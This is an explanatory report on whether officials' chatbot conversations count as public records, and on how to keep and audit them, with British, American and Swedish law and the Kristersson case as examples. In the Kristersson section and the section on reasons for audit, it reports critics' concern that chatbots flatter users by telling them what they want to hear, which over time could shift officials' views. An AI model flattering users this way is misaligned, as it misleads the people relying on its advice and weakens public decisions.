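# Record-keeping and audit of officials' conversations with AI chatbots

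## Why officials' chatbot conversations became a records question

Ministers, mayors and civil servants use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT to look things up, draft documents and think through policy. The services usually store these conversations. Since 2025, journalists have used government records laws, most of which are older than the chatbots, to obtain some of the officials' prompts and the chatbots' replies. In this report, record-keeping means deciding which conversations a public body must keep and for how long. An audit is a systematic inspection of conversations by someone other than the official who took part in them.

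### The Kristersson controversy

In August 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat, if only for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) dates the interview to 3 August. Kristersson gave examples of what he asked: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" He said his colleagues also used AI in their everyday work.

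Critics objected to Kristersson's use of ChatGPT. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," said Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, in Gizmodo's *Prime Minister of Sweden Dragged for Admitting He Uses ChatGPT*. She argued that the more a leader relies on the system for simple things, the greater the risk of trusting it too far. In the newspaper Aftonbladet, Signe Krantz wrote that AI "mostly guesses" and that chatbots tend to supply what they expect the user to want. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Min reported in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* that other experts worried about secrecy, because OpenAI's servers are in the United States and the company might train later models on sensitive state information.

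Kristersson's press secretary, Tom Samuelsson, dismissed the worry about secrecy, telling Aftonbladet that nothing security-sensitive went into the chatbot and that the prime minister used it "more as a sounding board". Graham Leadbitter, a Scottish member of the British parliament, has defended his own use of AI to write speeches. He explained in a newspaper column that he picks the subject and the evidence, asks for a specific type of document and checks that the result matches what he wants to achieve. That defence suits a speech better than a second opinion, because Leadbitter can check a draft against an aim he already has, whereas someone who asks whether to think the complete opposite is reconsidering the aim itself. Still, good advisers usually recommend asking for the contrary view, and doing so may even offset some of the sycophancy that Krantz complained of.

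Nobody outside Kristersson's office could settle the matter, because both the criticism and the reassurance depended on what he had typed. The public had only his description, not the chat log, meaning the stored conversation with its dates, settings and files. No request for his logs appears to have become public since, though someone may have filed one without publicizing it. In Britain, New Scientist had already obtained some of the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. In New Zealand, RJ Blackman asked Prime Minister Christopher Luxon for records of his and his staff's use of tools like ChatGPT. The request, *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, and other LLM usage*, has no published outcome.

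The security argument came up again in October 2026. On the 26th, the Swedish Government Offices, which comprise the prime minister's office and the ministries, blocked employees from using the browser versions of ChatGPT and of Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). Staff who try to open either one on a work computer are redirected to Microsoft's Copilot. The government said some employees had been using AI services whose providers had not signed an agreement with it to protect the information, according to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026). It had approved Copilot after a risk assessment and added further safeguards. Some staff can still use ChatGPT and Claude through a platform the Government Offices developed,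 as Dagens PS noted in *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026). The Swedish tax agency had already introduced its own block.

This shows that Kristersson's administration no longer thought it enough for each employee to judge what was safe to type, and wanted a contract behind every tool. It doesn't show that Kristersson himself typed anything secret. The question still concerns the sitting prime minister, since parliament approved him for another term on 30 November (Sveriges riksdag, *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister*, 2026).

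### How widely officials use chatbots

Officials of much lower rank do the same. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, announced the results of a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including the United States, Germany, India and Saudi Arabia. More than 70 percent used AI, but only 18 percent thought governments were using it effectively. Google sponsored the work.

The polling company Gallup found a lower figure for the United States alone. In the last quarter of 2025, 43 percent of American public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year, up from 17 percent in the second quarter of 2023, according to Smart Cities Dive. About 21 percent used it daily or several times a week, roughly double the share in 2023. Only 37 percent said that their organisation had a clear AI strategy. The share of private-sector employees using AI at least a few times a year was slightly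 lower than in the public sector, at 41 percent, according to Semafor's *More employees are using AI, survey finds*. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reported that the share for all American workers had reached 52 percent by the second quarter of 2026, so the public-sector share has probably risen as well.

The two surveys covered different countries, which may explain much of the gap between their results. Both asked about AI in general, not just chatbots, and neither headline figure distinguishes ministers from clerks. Gallup gives routine letters, summaries of long documents and recurring administrative tasks as examples of what public employees can do with AI. The figures are therefore a better guide to how many logs exist than to how many of them relate to a decision.

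Governments have also been buying the tools in bulk. In 2024 the European Commission introduced its system, GPT@EC, to help staff draft and summarise documents. In the same week as the Kristersson affair, OpenAI offered the entire American federal workforce ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for organisations, for a nominal one dollar for the next year.

### How a chatbot conversation works

An official opens a website or an app, usually signs in to an account, and types a question or uploads a document. Whatever the official types or uploads is called the prompt. The reply, called the output, comes from a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The model generates the output one word or part of a word at a time and normally chooses each one partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs.

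The official may then object, ask for a shorter version or change the subject. The model has no memory between these turns, so the service resends the earlier conversation with each new prompt, and the tenth output depends on the nine exchanges before it. A single output can therefore mislead when it is read without the rest of the log. A paragraph that warmly recommends a road toll may be the answer to "give me the best case for a road toll", and the next prompt may have asked for the best case against.

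The model also works from text that the official does not see. The provider places hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, before the first prompt. These may set the tone, rule out certain topics or supply the date. An employer that buys a business version can often add its own instructions. Some services also insert notes saved from the user's earlier conversations, or passages from web pages the program has just looked up. For any of these reasons, two officials who type the same question can get different advice, and the provider can change the hidden instructions or replace the model without telling them. A log of only the visible conversation does not record the hidden text or a change of model.

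Most services save each conversation in the account's history, where the user can reopen, continue or delete it. Many also offer a temporary mode that leaves nothing in the history. The provider may keep its own copy of a conversation for some time after the user deletes it. If officials use workplace accounts, an administrator may be able to search and export every employee's conversations. The public body normally has no copy of conversations held in a personal account, and must ask the official or the company for them.

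People already know how to file an email or a note of a meeting, but a chatbot conversation only partly resembles either. It also resembles a web search, but a search query is usually a few words long, while a prompt can run to several paragraphs and reveal which options the official is weighing and what the official already believes. A search also leads to pages that already exist, whereas a chatbot's output may exist only in that conversation.

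The sender and recipient of an email each hold a copy and can later explain what they meant. An adviser has professional duties and can appear before an inquiry, but talks with advisers seldom leave more than a brief note. A chatbot conversation can leave a complete transcript, but it has only one human party, and the chatbot cannot give evidence about what was said. If an investigator later asks the model why it recommended something, it generates a new answer rather than recalling the original exchange.

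Messages between officials on WhatsApp are perhaps the nearest precedent. Tom Felle draws the comparison in an article on ministers' prompts, *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts*, which johansen.se reposted. Britain's COVID-19 inquiry brought out messages among Boris Johnson, Matt Hancock and advisers such as Dominic Cummings, and showed that the government had come to make decisions in groups once regarded as informal. Canada's inquiry into the "Freedom Convoy" protests of 2022 likewise drew on officials' texts and private chats. Felle argues that the public has a right to see government work wherever it happens, and he places chat logs in the same grey area. The comparison holds best when an official uses a prompt for government work, such as drafting a speech or testing a policy. It is weaker when the official is only curious, and also because a prompt, unlike a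 WhatsApp message, may never have reached a colleague who could act on it.

### Three reasons to inspect a log

One reason to keep records of these conversations is to account for decisions. People affected by a ruling or a policy may want to know what the official relied on and whether it was true. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford whom Min quotes, calls reliability the biggest bottleneck in getting answers from language models. If a chatbot invents a statistic that later appears in a ministry's report, the log can show where it came from. A log most easily establishes exposure, meaning that the official saw a given output on the matter. Influence is a stronger claim, namely that the decision, its wording or the official's view would have been different without the chatbot.

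Inspectors may instead want to know whether secrets are safe, in which case the prompts and uploaded files matter far more than the outputs. An internal check at Trafikverket, the Swedish transport agency, found that staff had put sensitive information into ten different AI tools, as Dolejš reports in *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích*. This shows that such leaks happen, but not how often or how much harm they do. Inspectors can carry out these checks without making anything public, and publishing the logs could spread the information the checks are meant to protect.

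The remaining reason concerns the official more than any one decision. Dignum's fear of overconfidence and Krantz's complaint about flattery both concern effects that build up slowly. A leader who consults the same agreeable adviser every day for years might become surer of his opinions, or come to care about different things. A lasting change in an official's aims or concerns is called value drift. Courtiers and party strategists have always had the chance to change leaders in this way, but a chatbot has wider reach. One company's product may advise thousands of officials at once, and a single edit to its hidden instructions can alter the advice they all receive. No one has shown that this happened to Kristersson, and one conversation could not show it. An inspector would need logs covering months or years, and some independent evidence of what the official thought beforehand.

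The three purposes require different records. A few conversations from the weeks before a decision may be enough to explain it, and a security officer can delete a harmless log as soon as the check is over. But to study value drift, somebody has to keep the harmless logs too.

### Records laws and access laws

Two kinds of law apply to officials' chatbot conversations, and people often confuse them. Records laws, such as the US Federal Records Act, govern what a public body must keep, usually through retention schedules that set how long each kind of record stays on file before the body destroys it or sends it to an archive. Access laws govern what the body must disclose when a member of the public makes a freedom-of-information request, which is a legal demand for records the body holds. These laws, which include the US federal Freedom of Information Act, also list exemptions, the grounds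 on which the body may refuse.

The duty to keep a log and the duty to release it come from different laws. An agency might have to keep a minister's conversation about a trade negotiation for decades, yet be entitled to refuse every request for it during that time. A log that no exemption covers may also be unavailable because the official deleted it the week before the request arrived. Records law then determines whether the deletion was lawful.

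Sweden's strong access law lets everyone see official documents unless secrecy rules cover the contents. A document is official if a public authority holds it and either received it or drew it up, as the country's supreme administrative court, Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen (2025), summarised the rule. Whether a conversation on a chatbot company's servers meets that description depends on legal tests that differ from country to country. The Swedish rule does cover some machine-generated records. The parliamentary ombudsman, JO, has confirmed that an email log is an official document, and an internal memorandum cited in a JO decision makes the administrative department of the Government Offices responsible for requests for logs from its shared technical systems. It would therefore be clear where to send a request for conversations held on an approved workplace tool, but it might not be clear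 for those on a prime minister's personal account.

Swedish authorities should normally answer a records request on the day it arrives, but the Government Offices took eight days over the email logs. Kristersson's own office has been slower. It kept the newspaper Dagens Nyheter waiting a very long time for documents about Henrik Landerholm, Kristersson's childhood friend and former security adviser. The justice minister conceded in parliament that the prime minister and his staff should have handled the newspaper's requests more promptly, according to a formal question to Kristersson, *Statsministerns ansvar för utlämnande av handlingar enligt offentlighetsprincipen*, in the records of Sveriges riksdag. Those requests did not concern chatbots, but a journalist seeking the prime minister's chat logs would apply to the same office.

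## Deciding whether a conversation is an official record

When a public body receives a request for a chat log, its staff must first decide whether the access law covers the log, and only then whether an exemption applies. Steve Zansberg, an American media lawyer, follows this order in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). He wrote that, as of September 2026, no court had published a decision applying the federal Freedom of Information Act or a state access law to officials' conversations with chatbots.

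Officials have to work from definitions that lawmakers wrote with letters, emails and databases in mind. British, American and Swedish laws all define an official record, roughly, as recorded information that concerns public business and that a public body holds or controls. They differ over whether a conversation counts as soon as a computer saves it or only once somebody has put it to official use.

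### Britain

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public authority for information it holds. Section 84 defines "information" as information recorded in any form. The Act therefore covers a saved chat, even if nobody has filed it, finished it or relied on it, but not an unrecorded remark in a corridor.

The authority must also hold the information, which it can do in two ways under section 3(2). Paragraph (a) covers information the authority holds itself, other than on behalf of someone else. This excludes, for example, a minister's family photographs on a department's computer. Paragraph (b) covers information another person holds on the authority's behalf. Lawyers usually associate this with contractors and storage companies, but it can also cover a chat on an AI company's servers or in a minister's own account.

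The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates the Act in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. In *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (22 October 2026), it advises that when staff use AI for work, the Act covers both their prompts and the outputs. If the tool keeps past conversations, those are recorded information under section 84, and an authority must search the tool when a request covers them. An authority may not withhold an output merely because it is wrong, but should release the text and explain its doubts.

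Most of that guidance concerns members of the public who use AI to write their requests, and only a few sentences cover officials' own chats. The ICO refers readers to its older general guidance for the harder question of whether an authority "holds" a particular conversation. Authorities still have to decide that case by case, as Peter Kyle's department had to with his ChatGPT account. The guidance does not bind the tribunals that hear appeals, though an authority that ignored it would probably lose a complaint to the ICO.

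### American federal agencies

The federal Freedom of Information Act covers "agency records" but does not define them, so the courts have had to. In *Cause of Action Institute v. Office of Management and Budget* (2021), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit treated a document as an agency record only if the agency had created or obtained it and controlled it at the time of the request. If the agency and the requester disagree, the agency has to prove that the document is not an agency record.

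The case is the nearest thing to a precedent on chat logs. A transparency group had asked for about six months of the web browsing histories of four senior officials, among them the budget director, Mick Mulvaney, and the agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue. The agencies did not dispute that they had created the histories, so the case depended on control, which the court assessed by four factors:

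- *Whether the agency intended to keep control.* Judges look at the agency's policies and conduct here, and not at the employee's private wishes. Both agencies mostly let employees delete their histories, and the browsers erased the rest within a few months.
- *Whether the agency could use and dispose of the document as it liked.* Other staff could generally see a history only with the user's help or during a misconduct inquiry.
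- *Whether agency staff had read or relied on it.* They had not. The court noted that actual use is often the decisive factor, and that use by employees other than the author is an important consideration.
- *Whether the agency had made it part of its files.* It had not, although the histories sat on its computers.

The group argued that the agencies could have imposed stricter control, but the court considered only the control they had actually exercised and ruled against the group.

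These factors would favour a requester if the agency supplies the chatbot accounts, saves all conversations and stops employees from deleting them. They would favour the agency if an official uses a free account that nobody else can open. The factor of use could favour either side. If an official pastes a chatbot's output into a briefing that colleagues rely on, the briefing is plainly an agency record, but the colleagues may never have seen the chat it came from.

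The Federal Records Act defines a federal record as recorded information that an agency makes or receives in connection with public business, and that it preserves, or ought to preserve, as evidence of its activities or for the value of the data. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how agencies should apply that definition to AI. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the guidance to 21 August 2026. The guidance affects many people, since more than 3.4 million people across government were using AI in May, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

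The National Archives told agencies in a memo that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. The status of material from the platform depends on whether the agency relies on it in a decision, uses it for official business, circulates it or brings it into an agency system. In one example, an employee researching a white paper leaves the chatbot's logging on in case she needs to look back, but then changes her subject and never saves, shares or uses the answers. Her chats are probably not records. In another, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. When its security department extracts one employee's log to investigate misuse, the extract becomes a record.

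Under the memo, "received" also has a narrow meaning. Text on ChatGPT or Claude is not necessarily received by the agency until someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it officially. Government Executive reported that, under the memo, uses of commercial programs such as Gemini and ChatGPT are likely not federal records, but the relevant sentence in the memo concerns the software itself. An agency may well have to archive what an official did with ChatGPT, even though it need not archive the program.

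A month later Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warned that agencies which fail to create records of their AI interactions shield their decisions from oversight. Case law firmly supports this worry, because an agency that never captures its chats has weak control over them and so has little to release. The National Archives gives some protection. Material can be "appropriate for preservation" even if the agency has no policy for keeping it, and agencies must document how they arrive at basic policies and decisions. An agency could not properly treat a chat that settled a policy as a private note just because nobody saved it. But the National Archives leaves the decision mainly to each agency, and outsiders can hardly challenge a judgement about a chat they don't know exists.

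### American states

State laws often cover more. North Carolina's applies to anything that officials make or receive in connection with public business. *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026), from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, says that officials "make" their prompts and "receive" the outputs. California's law covers writing about public business that an agency prepares, uses or retains. *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026), from the California Special Districts Association, suggests that employees prepare prompts, use outputs and may retain logs even when a company stores them.

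Washington State's definition has a similar list of verbs joined by "or", so a document only has to meet one of them. King County, which includes Seattle, tells its staff that both prompts and results are public records if they relate to county business. Schwabe, a law firm advising the state's ports, more cautiously says that an output certainly can be a public record and a prompt might be. Under definitions like these, an employee who types a prompt about public business has arguably already prepared a record, whatever happens to the answer. The federal white-paper researcher's conversation could therefore be classified the opposite way in Seattle.

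States disagree about logs that only a company holds. In a case heard by North Carolina's Court of Appeals in 2023, the city of Charlotte argued that it did not possess its council members' answers to a survey, because they existed only on the servers of Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that had run the survey for the city. The court rejected this argument. It ruled that "constructive possession" was enough, and that the city had it because its contract let it demand the data at any time. The UNC School of Government thinks the terms of a chatbot account might have the same effect.

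California's courts have ruled the other way, at least for some data. Harkins (2021), in *Browser histories are not public records*, cites a 2019 California appeal in which a contractual right to access data did not amount to possession or control. That makes the CSDA's point about company-held logs weaker than its points about prompts and outputs. A requester could answer that employees read and write their chats every day, so the agency uses the logs as well as having a right to access them.

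Zansberg would settle most of these doubts in favour of access. According to the summary of his article that Reason published, prompts and outputs that officials use for public business should generally count as records. In the article itself, he also argues that the public is entitled to know about the algorithm and the data behind the answers. Existing law gives that claim less support. A city that subscribes to ChatGPT does not have the model's inner workings or training data, so it cannot release them. The National Archives treats AI software as a federal record only if an agency creates it, pays a contractor to create it or substantially changes a commercial product.

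### Sweden

Under Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act, which is part of the constitution, a document is official if an authority holds it and either received it or drew it up. The government's *En analys av tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen vid myndigheters användning av artificiell intelligens* (Regeringen, 2026) explains that "document" covers text, images, and recordings that people can read or hear only with technical aids. A saved chat clearly counts as a document under this definition.

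An authority holds digital material if it can make it readable with equipment it uses itself. Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen's *HFD 2024 not. 35* (2024) includes an administrative court of appeal's decision on a request to see some compiled computer programs on that court's own screen. The court had no tool that could display them as the applicant wanted, so it did not hold them in that form. An authority can normally open the chats in its own workplace tool, but it is much less clear that it can open chats in an official's private account, for which only the official has the password.

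The hardest part is deciding whether the authority received the chat or created it. A document from outside becomes an official record when it arrives. A document the authority writes itself generally becomes one only when the authority sends it out, closes the case it belongs to or otherwise finishes it. The authority's own drafts and notes usually don't count unless it archives them. A chatbot's output is therefore an official record as soon as it reaches the official if the AI company counts as a sender, but an unfinished draft if the chatbot is only a tool for working on the official's own text.

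Under the Act, an authority does not "receive" the result when someone merely carries out technical processing or storage of a document the authority supplied. This provision fits a chatbot that shortens an uploaded memo, but it fits badly when an official asks for advice on tax policy, because the authority has supplied only a question and the substance of the answer comes from elsewhere.

A requester might also invoke the Act's rule that registers an authority keeps continuously are official without waiting for a case to close. The parliamentary ombudsman relied on that rule for email logs in *Kritik mot Regeringskansliet för långsam handläggning av en begäran om utlämnande* (2025). The email log contains only times, senders, recipients and subject lines, so a list of when each employee used the chatbot would resemble it, but the conversations themselves would not.

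No Swedish court or ombudsman appears to have ruled on an official's prompts. The government has ordered an inquiry into how the right of access applies when authorities use AI, and restated the constitutional test in the terms of reference.

### The comparisons with search history and email

Until courts rule on chatbots, lawyers will argue by analogy with older technology. They can liken chatbot logs to browsing history if they represent an agency that wants to withhold them, or to email if they represent a requester.

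The comparison with browsing works best for quick questions. An official who asks a chatbot what a technical term means is asking for their own benefit, and no colleague sees the answer. The D.C. Circuit held that documents employees use only for convenience are ordinarily not agency records, and the National Archives uses the same idea of "personal convenience". Schwabe suggests that prompts on their own may be equivalent to browser history, which Washington State treats as short-lived material.

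The comparison with browsing histories works less well for longer conversations. A browser compiles its history automatically, and the D.C. Circuit doubted in a footnote whether the agencies had created the histories. Harkins, whose law firm represents public agencies, took this to mean that a record requires some intention to create one. That doubt doesn't apply to a prompt, which an official composes deliberately. A browsing history also lists only addresses, while a chat log contains the text itself, sometimes including a paragraph that later appears in a letter.

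Courts disagree about whether records of web browsing are public records. In *Belenski v. Jefferson County* (2015), a Washington court held that automatically generated logs of internet access were. Schwabe reasons that if those logs count, a prompt someone deliberately wrote might count too.

*A Penny for Your Browsing Habits*, a Yale Journal on Regulation article about the lower court's decision in the federal case, objected that the four factors leave out how much a document would tell the public. A final decision-maker's browsing history could reveal which sources that person consulted and favoured, but the article doubted that such histories would be worth the effort of reviewing, partly because an official may visit a website only to learn what opponents think. A single chatbot prompt can be just as ambiguous, but the surrounding turns often clarify it, while a list of web addresses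 lacks that context.

Email is the better comparison when considering where the text is stored. The UNC School of Government points out that if storing a chat on a private company's servers exempted it from public records law, much government email would be exempt too, which no one accepts.

Unlike an email to a colleague, a chatbot prompt goes only to a program, so it has not circulated, and circulation is one of the things that makes a document a federal record. The employer also usually runs the email system and can search it, whereas chats on a free service may exist only in a browser's temporary memory or in a personal history that the employer cannot easily export. People also use chatbots to try out thoughts they would not yet send to anyone, which makes part of a chat log more like a notebook.

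Neither comparison fits every chat, because one account can contain both a dictionary query and a two-hour drafting session. Washington's State Archivist instead recommends that staff ask what the interaction was about and why it took place. The archivist meant these questions for choosing how long to keep a chat, but they also work for deciding whether it is a record.

### Five hard cases

If a minister tests a budget proposal on a ChatGPT account they pay for themselves, the Act probably covers the chat in Britain, because the minister holds it on the department's behalf. American courts have often refused to let officials escape access laws by using private equipment. The D.C. Office of Open Government, which trains the city's staff who handle requests, cites state supreme court rulings on work texts on a personal phone in Washington State (2015) and on records in private accounts in Vermont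 (2017). The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of a federal official's private email in 2016. However, the National Archives' reading of "received" is less favourable to a requester if nobody has downloaded the chat.

Sweden's ombudsman has dealt with a comparable case involving email. According to JO's *Offentlighet och sekretess samt yttrande- och tryckfrihet*, a consultant sent a draft report to the private addresses of several officials in the municipality of Arvika, and the officials broke the rules by not treating it as an official document. The ombudsman could apply the same reasoning to a private chatbot account, provided that the output counts as something the authority received. Everywhere, though, the practical obstacle is searching for the records. The D.C. office advises against seizing an employee's phone. Instead, the employee whose conduct is in question searches it in good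 faith and decides which records are relevant to hand over.

A second difficulty is that one chat can mix private and official questions. The minister might ask about a parent's care home and, a few prompts later, about a national cap on care-home fees. The British Act gives a right to information, not to whole documents, so the department can release the exchange about fees and leave out the one about the parent. Staff in Washington, D.C. could do much the same by treating the private part as outside the request or blacking it out on privacy grounds.

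Splitting up the chat can remove important context, however. The D.C. Office of Open Government notes that in 2020 a federal court treated a text-message conversation as a single record and stressed the importance of its context. Context matters even more with a chatbot, since the parent's situation may have shaped the advice on fees. A department could black out the personal details but show that a private exchange came first and how long it was. In Sweden, it is not settled whether the whole chat is one document or each output is a separate one.

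If an official deletes a chat on the day of the conversation, whether a request can reach it depends on when the request arrives. British and American federal law look at what the body holds or controls at that time, so a request made after the deletion will usually fail. It might succeed if the employer or the AI company still has a copy that the body can retrieve, and North Carolina's idea of constructive possession would help a requester there. Once someone has requested a record, the body may have to stop it from being deleted. The Swedish Government Offices' email log erases itself after 14 days, and the ombudsman told them to keep requested entries from being erased. The D.C. Office of Open Government tells its agencies to preserve any requested record.

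If an official used a chat to decide who got a grant, the chat was a record even if it was deleted the same day. Chats can also be deleted by accident, and Schwabe warns that a conversation in a browser may be lost when the employee closes the tab. Under the federal access test, however, the employees' freedom to delete their histories in the browsing case counted as evidence that the agencies did not control those histories. An agency whose careless settings let employees delete chats can therefore argue more easily that the chats were never agency records.

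Jurisdictions disagree most about drafts that nobody uses. For example, an official might ask a chatbot for a press statement, dislike it and write another by hand. Federal staff could probably treat the chat as a non-record. In North Carolina it may be a public record, though the official can often destroy it after a superior approves the final version. The British Act covers it for as long as it exists. In Sweden the rule excludes it if it is the authority's own unfinished work, but the rule did cover the consultant's draft in Arvika. Pennsylvania's state government has fought over similar material at a later stage, when exemptions are decided. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reported that the governor's office called employees' chats notes.

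Tests that depend on use are weak in these cases because often only the official knows what was used. An official who reads three options and picks one because the others look worse has relied on all three, but only one appears in the final paper. The federal guidance could cover the rejected options as material the official relied on in a decision, but an official who thinks of them as discarded drafts is unlikely to save them.

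Finally, a minister may receive a chatbot's advice through an aide without ever opening the chatbot. The browsing case offers some guidance, because the court gave weight to use by people other than the author. Earlier rulings had made the same distinction for appointment calendars, which were agency records if officials distributed them to senior staff but not if they kept them private. By that reasoning, an output becomes a federal record once the aide sends it to the minister for official use. The prompt may not become a record unless the aide also saves it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes, so the file could contain the output without the prompt.

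British law treats the aide's prompt like any other work prompt, unless the aide was working for the party rather than the department. In Sweden, an aide who passes a note to a minister within the Government Offices has generally not sent it out of the authority, so that step alone does not make it official. A request for only the minister's chats will miss those in the aide's account, which is why RJ Blackman's request in New Zealand covered the prime minister's staff. The aide's log can show only that the aide saw the output. To show that the minister saw it too, a requester would need the briefing or email that carried it.

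## Capturing and keeping the conversations

When an aide emails a minister a paragraph written by a chatbot, the email rarely shows what the aide asked or which other answers the aide rejected. Preserving that information requires saving the conversation before the aide, their employer or the chatbot company deletes it.

### What a complete record contains

In an invented example, an aide to a transport minister asks a chatbot one evening whether the government should stop subsidising a night ferry. The table compares the full record of the exchange with the bare text the aide might paste into an email.

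| Item | Full record | Bare text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Should we end the night ferry subsidy? Use the survey." | Same |
| Output the aide kept | "Yes. Most people in the survey rarely use it." | Same |
| Earlier output | "Keep it until spring. Winter passengers have no other way home." The aide then pressed the button for a new answer. | Missing |
| Time | 4 March, 21:14 to 21:19 | Missing |
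| Account | The aide's workplace account | Missing |
| Model and version | The provider's cheaper model, in its February version | Missing |
| Hidden instructions | "Give one clear recommendation in under 30 words." | Missing |
| Saved memory | "The user's minister wants to cut subsidies this year." | Missing |
| Uploaded file | A 40-page survey. The service read the text but not the chart of winter passengers. | Missing |
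| Retrieved sources | Pages 3 and 11 of the survey | Missing |
| Deletions | One later prompt, which the aide deleted at 21:19 | Missing |

Someone who reads only the bare text will conclude that the chatbot advised ending the subsidy. The full record shows that it first advised keeping it, that it had a note about what the minister wanted, and that it never processed the winter figures.

Timestamps let a later reader place the chat in the order of events. If the minister signed the decision at noon, advice the chatbot gave that evening cannot have influenced it. The account shows whose login was used, but not who was typing if colleagues share a password.

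A record needs the name of the model because one tool may offer several. Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for its civil servants, let each user choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Redbox*, a public description of the tool by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). By DSIT's figures, the OpenAI models could take in roughly 96,000 words at once, Anthropic's 150,000 and Google's 750,000. A 120,000-word bundle of reports would therefore have been too long for the OpenAI models but not for the others. The developers also released a new version of Redbox more than once a week, so a record needs the version of the tool as well.

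Hidden instructions and saved memory explain why a chatbot answered as it did. DSIT kept Redbox's own instructions to a minimum because detailed ones had produced confusing answers in unusual cases. Commercial providers may not disclose theirs. The next best record is then the date and version, which an inquiry could use to ask the company which instructions applied that day.

A complete record of an uploaded file includes both the original and the text that the service extracted from it, because the two can differ. Redbox turned every upload into plain text, ignored images and did not follow links, and DSIT warned that headings, tables and footnotes could be lost. Someone who later opens the original file may see a table that the model never received in readable form.

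Even then, the model may have worked from only part of that text. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) ran its own version of Redbox, and DBT's *Redbox* describes how the program selected text for the model. It cut each document into passages and turned each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represented its meaning. It converted the user's question the same way, compared the lists and gave the model only the passages that scored at least 0.65, where 1 is the closest match. It could also fetch material from the government's website and Wikipedia.

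For Global Government Forum's *Digital Leaders Study 2024*, researchers uploaded ten transcripts about AI in British government to Redbox and asked for a summary. The first answer agreed with much of the researchers' own analysis, but it apparently drew on only six of the transcripts. They could tell because Redbox listed its sources. Without that list, a reader would assume that the summary covered all ten.

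Regenerated answers show what the official rejected. If a log leaves them out, an official who asked five times until the chatbot agreed looks the same as one who asked once. Similarly, a note that someone deleted a prompt at 21:19 shows the reader that the log has a gap, even when the text is gone.

### Why a later re-run cannot replace the record

An investigator who has only the prompt can rarely reproduce the answer the official saw by entering the prompt again. The model normally picks each word partly at random, so a long answer gives it many chances to choose differently. Suppose an answer is 300 words long and the model has a 99 percent chance of repeating its earlier choice at each word. The chance of getting the whole answer again is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. If the chance at each word is 90 percent, the chance of getting the whole answer again falls to about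 one in 53 trillion.

Developers can reduce the randomness in a chatbot's answers, but servers may still round their calculations slightly differently from one run to the next. When two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the chatbot picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word.

Exact wording matters less if every run gives the same advice. An investigator could submit the ferry prompt a hundred times and count how many answers recommend ending the subsidy. If all hundred do, the aide probably got that advice too. If only sixty do, the test shows that the chatbot tended to recommend ending it, but not whether the aide got that advice.

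The test also requires the same model, and governments change models for reasons unrelated to record-keeping. The US State Department replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in its internal chatbot, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available*. An internal document warned that, after the switch, the chatbot had no information from after May 2024. A diplomat who repeated an old question about an event after that date would be asking a system with no information about it.

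The sources a chatbot uses also change. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so an investigator who knows when a chat took place can recover the article that DBT's tool would have found. Earlier versions of most other web pages can't be recovered reliably, and a chatbot's saved memory may have changed many times since the conversation.

### Ways to capture a conversation

Officials who use a personal account can usually ask the company for an export of their chat history. When DSIT handled a request for Peter Kyle's chats, it found that a ChatGPT export contains a readable page of the conversations, technical files with the metadata, and any attachments. An export needs no preparation, so it can recover conversations that nobody planned to keep.

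Exporting the chats depends heavily on the official, because normally only the account holder can request the export, and that person can delete chats first. The export also mixes official conversations with private ones, which DSIT's staff had to separate. Staff may then drop the technical files, which few readers can use. The person who requested Peter Kyle's chats had asked for plain text, and DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) records that the department released it.

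A government that runs its own tool can record far more, including the tool's hidden instructions and the passages it retrieved. The tool's designers decide what to store and for how long, so this method fails if they store little. It also misses conversations that officials hold on other tools.

Many public bodies buy the business version of a commercial chatbot. With compliance logging, the service automatically copies prompts and outputs into a store that the employer's records staff can search, so employees don't have to remember to save conversations or judge which ones are important. The Swedish Government Offices' decision to redirect staff to Copilot should make it easier to capture conversations this way.

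Whether a conversation is kept can depend on the product's settings. The US National Archives noted that some products let individual users turn the log of their prompts and results on or off. National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* adds that default retention periods differ between services, and that some common services keep logs permanently unless the employer changes the setting. Logs normally belong to a user's profile, so closing a departing adviser's account may delete the adviser's chats. An office that changes supplier may lose everyone's chats. Contracts should therefore specify who owns the data and when the supplier must delete it, as the Australian archives also recommend.

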